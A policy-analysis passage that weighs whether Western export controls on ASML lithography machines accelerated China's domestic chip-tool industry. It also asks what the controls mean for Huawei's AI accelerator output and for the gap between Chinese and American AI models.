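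### Did the controls cause the effort?

The best evidence for Wennink concerns whose equipment Chinese chipmakers buy. In another December 2025 report, Reuters quoted a former Naura employee as saying that Chinese plants such as SMIC used to prefer American equipment and gave domestic suppliers little chance until the restrictions left them no choice. The same seems to have happened in lithography. SMIC has been testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine since September 2025, which gives the start-up feedback from a real plant.

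The timing of Aishengna's founding is also consistent with the controls being a cause. Two state-owned shareholders set it up in August 2023, a few weeks after the Dutch government published its rule on immersion machines, with registered capital of seven billion yuan (about $1 billion). They may have planned it before the rule was published, but the restrictions had been expected since the start of that year.

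But China's effort to build its own machines began even before Beijing's 2014 guidelines. SMEE dates from 2002, and a national programme for chipmaking equipment began funding Chinese lithography research in 2008. An optics institute in Changchun completed an EUV research project under that programme in 2017, when ASML was still free to seek buyers in China. Beijing backed the 2014 guidelines with its first national chip fund, which raised about 139 billion yuan.

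The state spent only about 6 per cent of the first fund on equipment and materials. Most of the money went to chip plants, which largely bought foreign machines. A second fund of about 204 billion yuan followed in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024, with more emphasis on equipment. The controls probably contributed to that shift towards equipment.

Comparing tools gives a rough test of Wennink's theory that open sales keep Chinese rivals weak. Between 2015 and 2022, Chinese plants could buy most American etching tools, yet Chinese etching firms improved. The plants could also buy ASML's immersion machines, and SMEE repeatedly failed to deliver its own. How hard a tool is to build seems to affect Chinese toolmakers' progress at least as much as whether foreigners will sell it.

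Naura's accounts support the same conclusion. Its revenue rose from 3.3 billion yuan in 2018 to 9.7 billion in 2021 and 29.8 billion in 2024. It roughly tripled in each three-year period, though the broad American controls began only in October 2022, during the second. AMEC's revenue grew by 90 per cent in the first period and nearly tripled in the second, which looks more like an effect of the controls. Neither company's record isolates the effect of the October 2022 controls, because the United States had already restricted Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, and China was building many new plants throughout.

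Economists have studied how export controls affect individual firms, but mostly on the seller's side. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues (2024) used supply-chain data to follow American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to US controls. These suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not cover, and showed no sign of finding replacements at home or in friendly countries. Their share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent more than market movements would explain, a combined loss of $130 billion, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing declined.

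That supports Wennink's warning about the cost to Western companies, but it cannot show whether Chinese toolmakers advanced faster as a result. The suppliers in the study were also American firms in many industries, and few had a monopoly comparable to ASML's.

A study of the reverse case comes closer to his main claim. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger, Schymik and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened after China restricted its exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. It found that patents and exports outside China surged in the industries that relied most on these metals. So restricting sales of an important input can spur innovation among the buyers. But those buyers could use less of a metal or substitute another, whereas an EUV machine has no full substitute. Patents are also a poor guide to whether a machine will work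 in a factory.

Wennink's successor, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that Chinese lithography makers had made no notable progress and lacked drive, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). If export controls motivate Chinese firms as strongly as Wennink believed, seven years without EUV should have produced more progress than Fouquet described. However, Fouquet was reassuring investors, and ASML has reason to play down Chinese competition to shareholders and play it up to governments.

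China was already trying to build its own chipmaking machines, and the controls seem to have given its toolmakers customers and a larger share of state money. Nobody has shown how many years this saved them, or whether it outweighed the harm from having less access to foreign machines and parts.

### Has ASML lost the Chinese market?

Wennink expected European suppliers to lose the Chinese market once China could make its own machines. So far, ASML's sales there have risen instead. The table shows China's share of ASML's machine sales, excluding servicing and upgrades, and the approximate value in euros. The shares for 2022 and 2023 come from Counterpoint Research, and those for 2024 and 2025 from ictbusiness.biz's *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*. The 2026 figure is a forecast and covers all sales, including servicing.

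| Year | China's share | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16% | €2.2 billion |
| 2022 | 15% | €2.3 billion |
| 2023 | 29% | €6.4 billion |
| 2024 | 41% | €8.9 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | €8.1 billion |
| 2026 | about 20% of all sales | about €9 billion |

China's share rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third, according to Caixin Global (2026). Stockpiling ahead of the Dutch rule is one possible explanation. ASML gave another in its 2023 annual report, which TechPowerUp quotes. It said Chinese customers had received far fewer machines than they ordered in the previous two years, and that it could fill those orders when other customers delayed theirs. In October 2025, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, dismissed concerns about stockpiling, according to Parameter.

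The old backlog can hardly explain three strong years in a row. If China had stayed at 15 per cent of ASML's machine sales, it would have bought about €10 billion of machines from 2023 to 2025, but it bought about €23 billion. Some of the extra €13 billion must reflect growth in Chinese chipmaking. If much of it was early buying, though, ASML's Chinese sales should now fall well below their old level while customers use the machines they have stockpiled.

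They have not done so. ASML did warn in October 2025 that its Chinese sales would "decline significantly" in 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025), and China's share fell to roughly 16 per cent in the first half of the year. But much of that drop came from soaring sales elsewhere. ASML now expects total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for 2026, and its revenue from mainland China more than doubled from the second quarter to the third, according to CFi.CN's *ASML 26Q3业绩爆表 光刻机供不应求扩产再提速* (2026). If China accounts for a fifth of the year's sales, that is nearly €9 billion, compared with around €10 billion in 2024 on the same measure. Buyers may again be rushing to buy machines, this time ahead of the MATCH Act.

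None of this refutes a forecast for 2036, and the sales figures leave out the EUV machines that China would have bought if it could. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) describes AI demand that exceeds the company's capacity, so an EUV machine withheld from China goes to another customer and the lost sales are currently small. They would be larger in a slump. Investors have begun to take a Chinese rival seriously, since ASML's shares fell 8 per cent on the day The Information reported the first five immersion machines.

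## If China catches up in the end, what do the controls achieve?

Defenders of the controls can accept Wennink's forecast and still reject his conclusion. He acknowledged in January 2023 that China would need time to build its own machines, and defenders see gaining that time as the purpose of the policy. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, described this aim in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first broad American controls. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

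AI is the main reason they think a few years matter. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative Washington think tank, argues that scale is increasingly an advantage in leading AI work, because more computing power lets a company train larger models and run more experiments. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, an AI company that competes with Chinese developers. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he wrote that AI systems may eventually help to build better AI systems, so a temporary American lead could become a lasting one. He was writing about chip exports, but the same reasoning applies to the machines that make the chips.

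The controls give the West a lead that lasts only until China catches up, but a Western toolmaker that loses the Chinese market to a local rival may never win it back. The controls make sense if AI becomes decisive for military or economic power while the lead lasts. If it doesn't, the West will have given up a market for very little. Wennink does not seem to have answered this argument. He said that military chips mostly use old technology, but he appears to have made no public statement on AI safety.

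His successor, Christophe Fouquet, has given some support to the idea that controls buy time. In September 2024 he told a conference in New York that the existing restrictions were slowing China's progress in chipmaking, according to Sterling's *ASML CEO* (2024). The remark also suited ASML, since it implied that Washington did not need to tighten the restrictions.

### From lithography machines to AI compute

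An AI accelerator, a chip that trains and runs AI models, combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, with memory that feeds them data. Without EUV, SMIC cannot pack transistors onto logic dies as densely as TSMC can. The research group Epoch AI, in a September 2026 analysis, put SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips reaches about 224 million, so SMIC needs roughly twice as much silicon for the same circuit.

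Multi-patterning makes that silicon more expensive because it slows production and adds defects. Defects ruin a larger share of AI chips than of phone chips because AI chips have larger dies. If defects land at random with density D, the share of dies of area A without any defects is roughly e^(−A×D). Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip with a die of 137 square millimetres, where 70 per cent of the dies work. At the same defect density, only 12 per cent of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would work.

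This is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies for its 2026 accelerator, the Ascend 950. Its 2025 model had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. The Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, has two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, the smaller size would raise the share of good dies from about 18 to 35 per cent, but it also leaves less room for circuits. The Ascend 950 has about half the computing speed of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. The think tank CEIAS considers the best Chinese chips closer to what Nvidia sold about five years ago than to Nvidia's current products.

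Huawei is trying to get around the limit in ways that fit Wennink's prediction that Chinese engineers would find their own solutions. It plans to link 8,192 accelerators into a single system, whereas Nvidia's standard rack has 72, though congestion may slow data moving between distant chips. It has also started to stack two layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Huawei reports that this raised the transistor density of its 2026 phone chip by 54 per cent. Export rules leave much of the necessary bonding equipment uncontrolled. But Epoch AI does not expect a stacked Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia should have stacked chips made on a far denser process.

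### How much compute China has

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's are much faster, so the group converts both totals into the number of H100 chips with the same computing speed. Huawei's output is then equivalent to 880,000 H100s, just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the figure is only 6 per cent.

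Other estimates are lower. Feith cites the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, which puts Huawei at 1 to 2 per cent of American output. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* gives less than 1 per cent, but it counts only the 750,000 chips of Huawei's newest type. All three estimates are based on the chips' theoretical speed. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so the difference in actual use is probably larger.

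China's total compute is less meagre because it also has foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including what China makes itself. Smuggled chips may account for a third of China's total. The central estimate for smuggled compute is equivalent to 660,000 H100s through the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records suggest that some of these chips may have come through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

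Only part of this gap comes from lithography. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 for chips of the 7-nanometre class and better. A wafer fits about 140 dies the size of the Ascend 950's. If 35 per cent of them work and each accelerator needs two, one wafer supplies about 25 accelerators. Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators would take about 5,000 wafers a month, less than a tenth of SMIC's capacity. Even if only 10 per cent of the dies worked, Huawei would need less than a third of that capacity. SMIC has other customers, but it can evidently make more logic dies than Huawei can use at present.

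Memory is the tighter limit. The fastest accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the logic chip. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024, and Chinese makers are only beginning to produce it in quantity. Epoch AI expects half of the 1.5 million accelerators to use slower memory, only 240,000 to use Chinese HBM, and the rest to use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM.

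The balance should change as Chinese memory production grows. The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's advantage if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, so the totals are much larger than the present gap of about 25 times.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |

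By 2028 the weakness of Huawei's chips would hold it back almost as much as the shortage of memory. Lithography is one cause of that weakness, along with chip design and packaging. Memory makers use lithography machines too, so the two limits partly overlap. Still, the machine controls seem to explain a fairly small part of Huawei's low output in 2026 and should matter more towards the end of the decade.

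Rules on chip sales can change China's position much faster. A House committee said that Washington had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters report of 19 November 2026 listed by the Council on Foreign Relations. If all of them were Nvidia H200s, which calculate as fast as the H100 but have more memory, they would match Huawei's entire output for 2026. But approval does not guarantee delivery. Washington cleared H200 sales to ten large Chinese firms in May, and Chinese regulators then held up the deals, according to Forkast.

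Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, warned in December 2025 that three million H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that every chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies, because factories cannot meet demand. Both therefore want to restrict chip sales as well. The delay argument probably requires this, because keeping lithography machines from China does little to hold back its AI if American firms sell it the chips.

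### Why Chinese models are close behind

China's best AI models are much closer to the American ones than you would expect from its chip output. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind the leading closed ones. The true gap is presumably larger, because the leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released.

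This is awkward for defenders of the controls, because if a lead of several years in chips produces a lead of only several months in models, the controls may delay China much less than the lithography gap suggests. They may even have encouraged Chinese developers to do more with fewer chips. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), chip scarcity probably prompted many of the efficient methods that Chinese companies have published, which would be an example in software of the mechanism Wennink describes.

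But Chinese developers have not closed the gap with Chinese chips alone. Epoch AI expects them to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. When DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese developers, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia's. Its V4 model of April 2026 was trained partly on Huawei chips, but Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei did not specify the stage. This matters because the first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of words or word fragments, needs far more compute than the later fine-tuning.

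Chinese companies also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. An American official told Reuters in November 2026 that Washington considers it the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation reduces the compute a follower needs, but someone else must first have built the stronger model, so it would be less useful to a Chinese company that wanted to take the lead.

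A comparison of the best models also leaves out how widely each country can use them. Running a trained model for millions of users, or as thousands of agents at once, takes a great deal of compute. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run models, not to train them. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but they would equal only about 80,000 H100s.

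For one very large training run, the amount of compute a single developer can gather matters more than the national total. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that the United States had 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but considers China's ability to concentrate its compute more important than these totals. American compute is spread across several rival companies. If Beijing directed enough chips to one developer, that company could compete with the leading developers even though China as a whole was far behind.

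### Selling China older machines

ASML's current leaders propose a different way to keep China behind: selling it older machines and withholding the best. In May 2026 Fouquet told Reuters that the immersion machines ASML still sells to China use technology from 2015, eight chip generations ago. He compared a full ban to leaving someone in a desert without food, and asked, "How long does it take you to make your own garden?" (quoted in Global Times' *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools*, 2026).

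He developed the point in a Financial Times interview that September. According to a Chinese-language summary by the Russian state agency Sputnik, *阿斯麦公司总裁：对技术出口施加过度限制将使中国更加强大* (2026), he accepted some restrictions as a response to legitimate concerns. But he said excessive restrictions leave people without hope, which makes them develop their own technology faster until they become strong competitors.

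In October, Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, applied this argument to the MATCH Act. Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026) reports him saying that the act would speed up China's development of competing technology. Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026) reports his warning that it could also lead to faster illegal copying. Dassen also revived Wennink's complaint about a double standard, noting that China already imports large numbers of 3- and 4-nanometre chips.

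Van Gerven (2025), in *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US*, describes Fouquet as more outspoken about the American-led bans than Wennink was. But Fouquet concedes more. Wennink objected even when the limits covered only EUV, while Fouquet accepts that governments may withhold the best machines and objects to going further. His position implies that controls of the right strength can keep China behind, which is close to what defenders of the controls believe.

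The dependence strategy has some logic, because Chinese plants rely on ASML's parts and engineers, which Western governments could withdraw in a crisis. Continued sales also leave Chinese toolmakers with fewer customers. A local supplier has already gained customers in AI chips, where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company has "largely" handed the Chinese market to Huawei. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

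Fouquet's desert comparison works less well for EUV. China has had no access to EUV machines since 2019, and its EUV programme is still much further from production than its immersion programme. The age of the immersion machines is also a weak argument for selling them, because SMIC uses such machines to make Huawei's AI chips. Licensing officials can refuse sales to advanced plants, but they have to be sure that each machine stays with the buyer they approved.

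It may also be too late to restore China's trust in foreign supply. Shanghai's Aishengna began building immersion machines while ASML could still sell older models to many Chinese plants. In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, Sanne van der Lugt said American controls had "successfully created a business case" for Chinese lithography. After years of tightening controls, a Chinese chipmaker has to plan for the next ban even if Congress rejects the MATCH Act. Continued sales would probably slow Aishengna's growth, but they are unlikely to persuade Beijing to stop funding the company.

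### Did the limits come too late?

The Dutch politician Dilan Yesilgöz has criticised the policy from the opposite side, arguing that the Dutch limits came too late. Her view has some support, since Chinese plants had months to buy immersion machines before the Dutch limits on them fully applied, and ASML's machine sales to China nearly tripled in 2023.

The United States made the same mistake with memory. Chinese firms stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last months of 2024, before US restrictions took full effect, according to Epoch AI. The stockpile was enough for one to two million Ascend chips and has supported much of Huawei's production since. Huawei also obtained about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre-class wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, despite the controls.

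Announcing limits well before they take effect may combine the disadvantages of restricting sales and allowing them. Chinese firms learn that they need their own suppliers, as Wennink warned, and have time to buy the foreign equipment they need until those suppliers are ready. An abrupt ban on all immersion machines in 2019 would have denied them that time, but it would also have disrupted production of the ordinary chips for cars and appliances that Europe depended on. The EUV restriction avoided both problems because it came before any EUV machine had reached a Chinese plant, and no ordinary chip production there relied on one.
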